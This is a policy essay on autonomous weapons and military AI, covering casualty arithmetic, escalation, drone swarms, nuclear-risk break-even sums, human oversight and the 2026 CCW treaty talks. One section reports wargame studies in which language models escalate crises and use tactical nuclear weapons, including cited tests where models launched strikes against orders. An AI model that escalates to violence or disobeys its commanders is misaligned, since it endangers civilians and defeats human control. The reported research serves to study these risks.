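A weapon can make each war less deadly and still raise total deaths if governments fight more often because they have it. Bogosian, the former artilleryman, tried to find the point at which this happens in a paper he wrote as an undergraduate. He assumed that half of war deaths are civilian, and compared what a government loses when its soldiers die with what it loses when comparable machines take their place. By his calculation, robots raise total casualties only if that difference is more than a third of the total cost of the war.

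Suppose a government estimates its total losses from a war, in lives, money and trade, at 90 units. If fighting with machines cuts those losses by 20 units, total deaths fall, but if it cuts them by 40, the government becomes so much more willing to fight that total deaths rise.

This result depends heavily on the halfway assumption. If machines replaced every soldier on both sides, only the civilian half of the deaths would remain, and the total would rise only if there were more than twice as much war. Bogosian's threshold therefore seems to imply that making war a third cheaper would roughly double the amount of war. Nobody has measured how governments respond to such a saving. Bogosian thinks the result could go either way, with robots more likely to save lives in wars of national security and more likely to increase deaths in foreign interventions, presumably because a country defending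 itself will fight almost regardless of the cost.

Few wars kill soldiers and civilians in equal numbers. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest figures, puts deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 at 94,700 or more. According to Puresource News, the programme counts 77,700 Russian and 14,000 Ukrainian personnel among them. Everyone else makes up about 3 per cent, although researchers can easily miss civilians who die in occupied towns. In Gaza, figures from Israel's own database implied that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Replacing all the soldiers with machines would prevent nearly every death in a war like Ukraine's, so such wars would have to become about 30 times as common to cancel the gain. In a war like Gaza's, a fifth more fighting would be enough to cancel it.

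Armies have not replaced their soldiers with machines. Russia and Ukraine have added drones to armies that still have large numbers of infantry, and they use the drones to attack each other's infantry. Their war, the one best known for drones, was also the deadliest of 2025. This does not prove that drones raised the number of deaths, but it counts against the idea that robots will fight each other while people stay at home.

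Bogosian also objects to the argument that autonomous weapons make war likelier by reducing the risk to a government's own soldiers. He argues that remotely piloted vehicles keep soldiers out of danger just as well. A ban on autonomy alone would still let governments fight without risking their own soldiers, at least where radio links work. He adds that the same reasoning would count against body armour and medics.

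### Faster escalation

Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, makes a broader case that the weapons will cause wars. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, expects more governments to be tempted by attacks that risk no soldiers and are hard to trace. He worries most about autonomous weapons facing each other. An army wants its weapon to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit anything predictable, so designers have a reason to make the weapon flexible and surprising, as well as faster than its opponent. Two such weapons could start a fight that neither side ordered and that people are too slow to stop.

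Bogosian replies that armies will hand over these decisions only when machines are at least as good as people at avoiding errors. That may be true of each machine alone, but it does not account for how opposing machines will interact. In May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Stock exchanges can suspend trading for everyone, but nobody can halt the machines of two hostile armies at once.

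His other reply is stronger. Losing a machine hurts less than losing a crew, so a clash between machines should be easier to settle. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate. But an Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a manned American aircraft nearby. If he was telling the truth, the lack of a crew made Iran more likely to attack as well as making the United States more likely to hold back.

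Nobody has good data on which effect is larger. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, repeats the warning that military AI could lower the threshold for war and leave leaders less time to think. Garcia also accepts that it could reduce casualties, but does not estimate the size of either effect.

### Small drones as weapons of mass killing

Aguirre also argues that some anti-personnel autonomous weapons should be classed with nuclear and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let a single person kill many people without an army's help. A palm-sized drone with an explosive charge might cost 100 dollars to mass-produce. If half of the drones fail, each death takes two of them, and Aguirre doubles the cost again for delivery, to 400 dollars per death. Killing 100,000 people would then cost 40 million dollars, and the drones might fit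 in one shipping container. Aguirre thinks people would be more willing to use them than a nuclear bomb because they could target an ethnic group or people in a certain uniform and leave buildings standing.

A commenter under Aguirre's post doubted nearly every step. 100-dollar drones flew only about 100 metres, and consumer models that flew a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one container would need half an hour to spread over a radius of 10 kilometres. By then the noise would have sent people indoors, where small charges could not easily reach them. Releasing the drones from many places would avoid the delay but complicate the timing. Cities could also install sensors and defensive drones, and only a state could build hundreds of thousands of attack drones.

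Aguirre answered that the commenter assumed attackers would improve slowly while defenders protected every street. He agreed that small states were a bigger worry than terrorist groups.

The war in Ukraine has since overtaken some of this exchange:

- The objection about range has aged badly. A small attack drone now commonly costs around 500 dollars and can fly ten kilometres or more.
- So has the one about logistics. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases, by its own account after 18 months of planning. That was a state operation with pilots and about a hundred drones, a long way from 100,000.
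- Manufacturing is less of an obstacle for a state than the commenter thought. Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024.
- Defence has done better than Aguirre feared, but not well. Jamming stops many drones, and Kherson has hung nets over its streets. Attackers have responded with lock-on software and with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

The estimate of 400 dollars per death looks far too low for an enemy who is prepared. Even if small drones caused all 94,700 deaths recorded in the war in Ukraine in 2025, and the two sides used only two million drones, each death would have taken 21 drones, or more than 10,000 dollars at 500 dollars each. Civilians taken by surprise would be much easier to kill than soldiers in trenches, and many of the drones in Ukraine were only carrying cameras or attacking vehicles, so the cost per death in a massacre probably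 lies between the two figures.

Labour may matter more than the price of weapons. When one commenter on Bogosian's post pointed out that a bullet can already kill for a quarter of a dollar, another replied that the main cost of shooting people is labour. The short-range drones that have killed civilians in Ukraine mostly needed a pilot for each attack. Autonomy would remove that limit, and we cannot tell from the Ukrainian figures how many people would die once it was gone.

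### The break-even sum

Aguirre compares the soldiers whom autonomous weapons might save with the people a nuclear war would kill. The weapons cost lives overall if

*rise in the probability of nuclear war × deaths in that war > lives saved in other wars*.

The commenter supplied numbers for the right-hand side. At the time, about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving at least one state. If automation cut this by 25 per cent, it would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. Aguirre estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in the first year. A rise of 0.065 percentage points in the probability of such a war over those 30 years would cancel the gain if the war killed 1 billion people, and a rise of 0.009 points would be enough if it killed 7 billion.

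Wars have become deadlier since then. Uppsala University counts 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. About 76,500 of these deaths were in one-sided attacks on civilians and 14,500 in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. That leaves 153,600 deaths in conflicts involving states, close to the 153,000 in *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026).

| Deaths a year in conflicts involving states | Cut from automation | Lives saved in 30 years | Rise that cancels the gain (1 billion dead) | Rise that cancels the gain (7 billion dead) |
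|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,000 (the commenter's figure) | 25% | 650,000 | 0.065 points | 0.009 points |
| 153,600 (2025) | 25% | 1.15 million | 0.115 points | 0.016 points |
| 153,600 | 5% | 230,000 | 0.023 points | 0.003 points |
| 153,600 | 100% | 4.6 million | 0.46 points | 0.066 points |

The new figure may be too high for a 30-year forecast. Rustad reports that battle deaths in the past five years exceeded those of the previous twenty, so the average would fall if fighting returned to earlier levels. Total deaths also vary widely from year to year. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000 for 2024, almost 58,000 fewer than in 2025. One-sided killing rose by more than that, mostly in Sudan, but the calculation rightly excludes it because better robots would not have stopped those massacres.

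None of this changes the answer much. Even if automation prevented every death in these wars for 30 years, a rise of less than half a percentage point in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit.

The result therefore depends on how much autonomous weapons change the chance of nuclear war. Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the next few decades, and supposes that the weapons would raise the chance by a tenth. At the low end, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 per cent, and if the war killed 1 billion people, the expected additional loss would be 500,000 lives, fewer than the weapons would save. At the high end, it would rise from 20 to 22 per cent, and with 7 billion dead the additional loss would be 140 million. The commenter's middle values, a 10 per cent chance and 4 billion dead, give 40 million. With those values and the 2025 figures, the weapons would do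 more harm than good if they raised the chance from 10 per cent to just 10.03 per cent.

Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that precisely. Aguirre gives no basis for his increase of a tenth, and the commenter who thought it too pessimistic had no measurement either. If the weapons made nuclear war slightly less likely, perhaps because clashes between machines cause less anger, the same arithmetic would strongly favour them. The calculation shows that a tiny effect on nuclear risk would outweigh everything else, but not whether that effect is good or bad.

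It also groups very different weapons together. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would give up any lives those weapons might save, but they are not the most obvious route to nuclear war. AI that misreads early-warning data or finds hidden missile submarines seems more likely to cause one, and the ban would not cover it. Aguirre notes that very effective missile defences could upset the nuclear balance, although he would not generally prohibit defensive weapons aimed at missiles. Campaigners who use his numbers need to explain how the particular rule they want would make nuclear war less likely.

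### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can at least test how AI behaves in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. They made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for the two safety-trained models that used them most, and about 7 per cent for one model without safety training. The researchers called the study a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

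Newer models play with more sophistication but are no more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

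All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents replaced its move with a more violent one.

The rules of these games strongly affect the results. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 320 games between models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games, in 42.5 per cent when the players could communicate, and in every game when they knew which round would be the last. Real crises seldom have a final round after which the players face no consequences.

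Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country they advised was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models recommended it in most runs whatever the language. But Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected to win. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

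Wording can also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the Rivera experiment with one small model. The average escalation score fell by 48 per cent when they made the model's output less random, and by 57 per cent when they told it to think about de-escalation before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. However, they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every threat would have received a very low escalation score. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites tests of 12 later models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour and models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

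The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used policy questions with fixed answers instead of games. It collected about 380,000 responses from eight models. On the questions about crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models recommended either using nuclear weapons or threatening to in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

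That sounds much more reassuring than Payne's results, partly because the studies count different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would mean a 28 per cent chance over a whole game.

#### What this says about real commands

The most useful finding for a military staff may be how often the models' answers varied. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks once will see one confident answer and no sign that the next might differ. Consistency is not enough either, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

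The games are much weaker evidence of how a real government would behave. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would be advising people who can ignore it. The fixed options leave out much of what diplomats do, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and developers have already replaced many of those. A military system would have its own instructions and documents, which could make it safer or more dangerous. The public does not know whether anyone at US Central Command has asked Claude about escalation.

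There is also little data on human players to compare the models with. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found in *Human vs. Machine* that simulated and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions in a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers, and recommend collecting them from experts using the same scenarios.

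They also want researchers to study people and models working together, which would come closer to the real danger. Researchers could give officers the same simulated crisis with and without a model's advice and compare how often they escalate. That would show whether a particular tool makes commanders more aggressive, and an army could act on the result before buying it. But it would not show whether the chance of nuclear war had risen from 10 per cent to 10.03 per cent.

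## Choosing which rule to ask for

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that only advises people, so advocates need to decide what they want to stop before they choose what to demand. They also need to ask how anyone would find out if an army broke the rule.

### Banning autonomous weapons

A total ban is the simplest demand and probably the hardest to defend. Taken literally, it would outlaw the guns that protect warships from missiles, and it is hard to name any civilians who would be safer without them. Most campaigners who talk about a ban therefore mean something narrower. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the ICRC among supporters of a "blanket ban", but the ICRC itself proposes banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Stop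 Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, welcomed that structure in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*.

The AI Now Institute asks for a broader rule, a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence shows that they are safe. This would have stopped Maven and Lavender, which a ban on autonomous weapons would have allowed, but it would also stop software that alerts troops to civilians or orders spare parts. Making armies prove that a targeting tool is safe seems reasonable. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether an army was obeying the moratorium because, as the institute points out, companies keep their systems secret and armies classify how they use them.

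A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would allow the ships' guns but forbid drones that hunt people. Such a ban is hard to define because vehicles have people in them. If it covers any target with a person inside, it also forbids autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, which makes it close to a total ban. If it covers only people on foot, an army could still let drones hunt cars. The 1997 landmine treaty drew a similar line, banning mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles.

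Compliance would be harder to check than it is for mines, because inspectors can count mines and watch a state destroy them. A drone that recognises only tanks today might recognise people after a software update. Inspectors could examine its training images, but after an attack they would not have its software and flight logs, which investigators in Ukraine also lack. The ban would probably work better against companies that sell such weapons openly than against armies that cheat.

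### The Red Cross's two tiers

Under the two-tier approach, states would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others. The ICRC's 2021 wording would ban weapons designed or used so that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".

Armies could use the remaining weapons only within limits. The limits might restrict a weapon to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. They would also cap how long it operates, how far it travels and how much force it applies, and require that a person can supervise it and switch it off in time. The limit on targets would address much of the problem of cars and trucks, because an ordinary truck is not military by nature even when it carries soldiers.

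The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Engineers can measure how often a neural network recognises a tank, but they usually cannot fully explain why it classified a particular picture as a tank. The 2021 text has "predicted and explained", whereas the ICRC's 2026 position paper has "predicted or explained". Lawyers could dispute whether either version bans a weapon that is predictable but impossible to explain. If it does, the ban covers most weapons that depend on modern image recognition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritise measured performance over explanation, partly because there is no standard way to measure how explainable a complex model is. The ICRC's clearest example of an unpredictable weapon is one whose machine learning changes how the weapon works after activation.

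Some of the limits would be fairly easy to check. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for a day, whatever its software. It would be much harder to establish what a commander knew about civilians in the area. An ICRC (2019) paper points out that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already require human supervision, predictable behaviour and a way to shut the machine down. But armies rarely let outsiders inspect their weapons the way regulators can inspect a factory robot.

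The two tiers do not cover decision-support systems, which the 2026 paper expressly excludes, or drones that use software only to follow a target the pilot has chosen.

### Defining weapons by how they behave

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include AI researchers at Harvard and a scholar at the US Army War College, would draw the line elsewhere. A system needs special oversight if it passes two tests:

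1. It cannot work without machine learning or similar AI methods, and these bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. The AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice and a human approves the attack.

This definition covers a different set of systems from the ICRC's.

| System | ICRC's definition | Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition |
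|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Covered | Not covered |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that seeks out radars | Covered | Not covered |
| Drone that finds its own targets with a neural network | Covered | Covered |
| Drone that follows a pilot's chosen target with a neural network | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Maven or Lavender | Not covered | Covered |

Passing both tests would not make a system illegal. States would join a voluntary consortium and agree on how to test such systems, for example by checking whether a model trained on vehicles in forests still recognises them in a desert. Each government would run the tests itself and could keep its secrets. That makes the plan easier for armies to accept, but everyone else would have to take an army's word that its weapon passed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a standing forum to a fixed treaty because the technology changes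 quickly. They want outright bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions or commands human soldiers.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, also bases its rules on autonomy. Its original definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is close to the ICRC's. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text but kept its approach. It requires the Pentagon to test and review these weapons and train their users, and the design must allow "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force.

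The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023). Breaking Defense later reported that the revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the directive calls for a new review after a substantial software update but never defines "substantial". Outsiders can't check how the Pentagon interprets the word. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

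The text may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December no revised version seems to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to cite.

The update could loosen the directive or broaden it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that the order behind this policy implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring Maven under the directive, but would not by itself make the review stricter.

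### Whether human approval protects civilians

Much of this disagreement is about how much protection human approval provides. If people reliably catch the software's mistakes, the law can concentrate on weapons that fire without approval.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants were told that this adviser was either extensively tested and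 trained or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to have made people overconfident in the AI. But the advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. The participants were also members of the public, not soldiers.

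*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

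Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have given the same answer as the AI to begin with. The public's results cover 1,592 rounds, almost exactly the number expected if they include every easy round with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45 per cent with AI).

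A harder task produced far worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. They saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for about two thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing.

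The most realistic experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite problem. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently describing the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that giving them more detail removed the difference. Carnegie stresses that this is a single study.

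People seem able to resist a machine when they can check what it tells them, which would reconcile these results. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and those who gave way to the robot had been less sure of their first answer. Distrust isn't always safer, though, because an officer who ignores the software may rely on a worse human report.

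None of the experiments reproduced an army that orders its officers to accept the software's output. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge Lavender's selections were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, better-trained officers would have changed little, because the fault was in their orders. In an older example from Horowitz and Kahn, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 killed three people, partly because the system made errors and partly because crews routinely relied on its automatic settings.

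### What control would need

A general duty of meaningful human control would apply to every attack, whatever the weapon, and states could write it to cover software like Maven. The usual objection, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues repeat, is that nobody can measure human control. The ICRC argues that human control should guide a treaty even if the text never explicitly requires it. Advocates who want it in the text need to say what an officer must have before an approval counts as human control, and the experiments and the strikes suggest four things.

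The first is time. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Suppose 20 people each worked 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, roughly the number US forces reportedly struck on their first day in Iran. Each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the work. Nobody outside the military knows how many people checked the real list or how far in advance they started. A rule could still set a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per officer.

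Officers also need information that lets them disagree. A dated photograph and the source of each claim give them something to check, which a score of 85 out of 100 does not. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI.

Training appears to help, although the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, such as doing much better in the practice rounds. Training has to continue after officers start using the system, because people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. Armies could plant false targets in exercises and record how many officers catch them, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

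Finally, officers must be able to reject targets in practice. An officer with the right to reject a target has little real choice if the commander expects the whole list approved by morning. Logs of rejected targets would help inspectors, because a unit that never rejects any either has very accurate software or is not checking.

Opponents can answer that a commander exercises control earlier, by choosing the weapon and its limits, as Schmitt and Thurnher argue. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* replies that earlier decisions cannot replace control during use, and that weapons may have to work at human speed. That would be a serious drawback in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. A sensible rule would probably require less supervision of a gun that fires at missiles than of software that proposes houses to bomb.

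### Limits on advice, and a pause after disaster

Advocates can ask for rules on decision-support systems without settling what control means in general. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken gradually as states substitute a machine's probabilities for legal judgement. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends clear human accountability, research into reliability, standards for buying the software, and training for everyone from operators to commanders. A defence bill in the US House would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences the choice of targets and weapons.

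Such rules would still allow a drone to hunt people by itself. Only the army's own records could show whether it followed the rules, so requiring the army to keep those records and show them to an outside auditor matters as much as the limits. The rules could also slow down software that spots civilians, unless states exempt warnings that advise against an attack.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes a rule for when these safeguards fail. If credible evidence of grave civilian harm emerged, the military would suspend the AI system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's part in the strike. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service fails more often than they have agreed to allow.

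The main advantage is that deaths alone would trigger the inquiry, without anyone first having to prove that AI caused them. Anyone could also check whether the public explanation had appeared.

Commanders would reasonably object that a pause could take away a useful tool in the middle of a battle, and that planners might go back to a worse one. They could also object that an enemy might invent deaths, or put civilians near a target, to trigger a suspension. A workable law would have to define "grave" and "comparable", and give the decision to someone outside the chain of command that ordered the strike. It might also let a commander keep using the system to warn of civilians but not to propose targets.

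### Promises between rivals

Advocates worried mainly about escalation might ask for confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other and how to raise complaints. Similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft could set minimum distances, require warning signals and set up a hotline for reporting malfunctions. Rivals could also exchange testing standards without handing over their software.

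The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Kahn and colleagues discuss, is a looser set of promises that is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. One provision urges states to train users to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias.

Measures like these usually forbid very little, so rival armies may accept them. Each side can see whether the other keeps its distance at sea or answers the hotline, but not how it chooses targets. These measures might prevent a war between two nuclear powers yet do nothing to protect civilians living where one side flies drones.

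### The Minab strike under each rule

The strike on the school shows how much these rules differ. The answers below assume that people approved the target and that the missiles then flew to the point those people had chosen, as the public evidence suggests.

| Rule | Would it have applied to the strike? |
|---|---|
| Total ban on autonomous weapons | No |
| Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | No |
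| The ICRC's two tiers | No, because they leave out decision-support systems |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition | Yes, to Maven, but it requires testing and does not forbid the strike |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Probably not to Maven |
| Meaningful human control | Only if it covers approved strikes; a breach if officers had no real chance to check the target |
| Limits on decision-support systems | Yes, if Maven helped to select or rank the target |
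| Pause and independent audit | Yes, but only after the children had died |
| Confidence-building measures | No |

Testing Maven's algorithms might not have helped, because software that recognises buildings perfectly can still receive an old file that lists a school as a barracks. A rule requiring a fresh check of any target file more than five years old would address that mistake more directly. The school had its separate entrances by early 2016, so such a check would have caught the entry, with or without AI.

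A warning alone might not have been enough, since officials reportedly ignored the ones they had. The software could instead block an old target until a named officer had recorded a new check. An officer in a hurry could still record a check without doing one, but investigators would know which officer to question.

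## Choosing where to press for the rule

Advocates can press for a rule at the CCW talks in Geneva, in the UN General Assembly in New York, at a treaty conference that willing states organise themselves, or inside the companies and universities that build the technology. The main military powers attend the Geneva talks, but any of them can block a decision there. They have no veto in the other venues, but they can ignore any rule adopted there.

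### How the Geneva talks ended

The CCW dates from 1980. It is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, most recently in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Every five years or so, a review conference decides what to work on next. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the 2021 conference ended without progress on autonomous weapons after Japan, the United States and other countries blocked moves towards binding rules.

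Two years later, states asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could propose what the rules might contain but not decide whether they would be law. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the group that its draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 countries had said the same, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but the legal form of the rules was still undecided.

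That left the decision to the review conference of 16 to 20 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States still wanted only voluntary guidelines, and Russia considered existing law sufficient.

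Britain, France and Germany fall between these camps. In 2022 France and Germany joined other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and to regulate the rest, but they did not insist on a treaty. Britain has argued that existing law is enough, and in 2023 it joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles that mostly spelled out what that law already forbids. If campaigners seek a treaty without Russia and the United States, these three governments will largely determine whether it includes Europe's biggest arms producers.

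Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, a weaker claim that is safer to quote.

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia began by contesting procedure. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), and on the Monday it blocked the agenda. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, had described similar tactics at earlier meetings and thought they helped explain why it was hard to find anyone willing to chair this one.

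*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It comes from a newsletter that clearly favours a treaty, but it tracks the wording closely.

| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the key phrases in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
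| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would set out existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions but might not be binding |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The majority made most of the concessions, hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. If that was true, better arguments in Geneva could not have changed the result that week.

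The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will then decide by consensus. The mandate no longer requires the experts to sort weapons into those the law forbids and those it only regulates, but the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should do this, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

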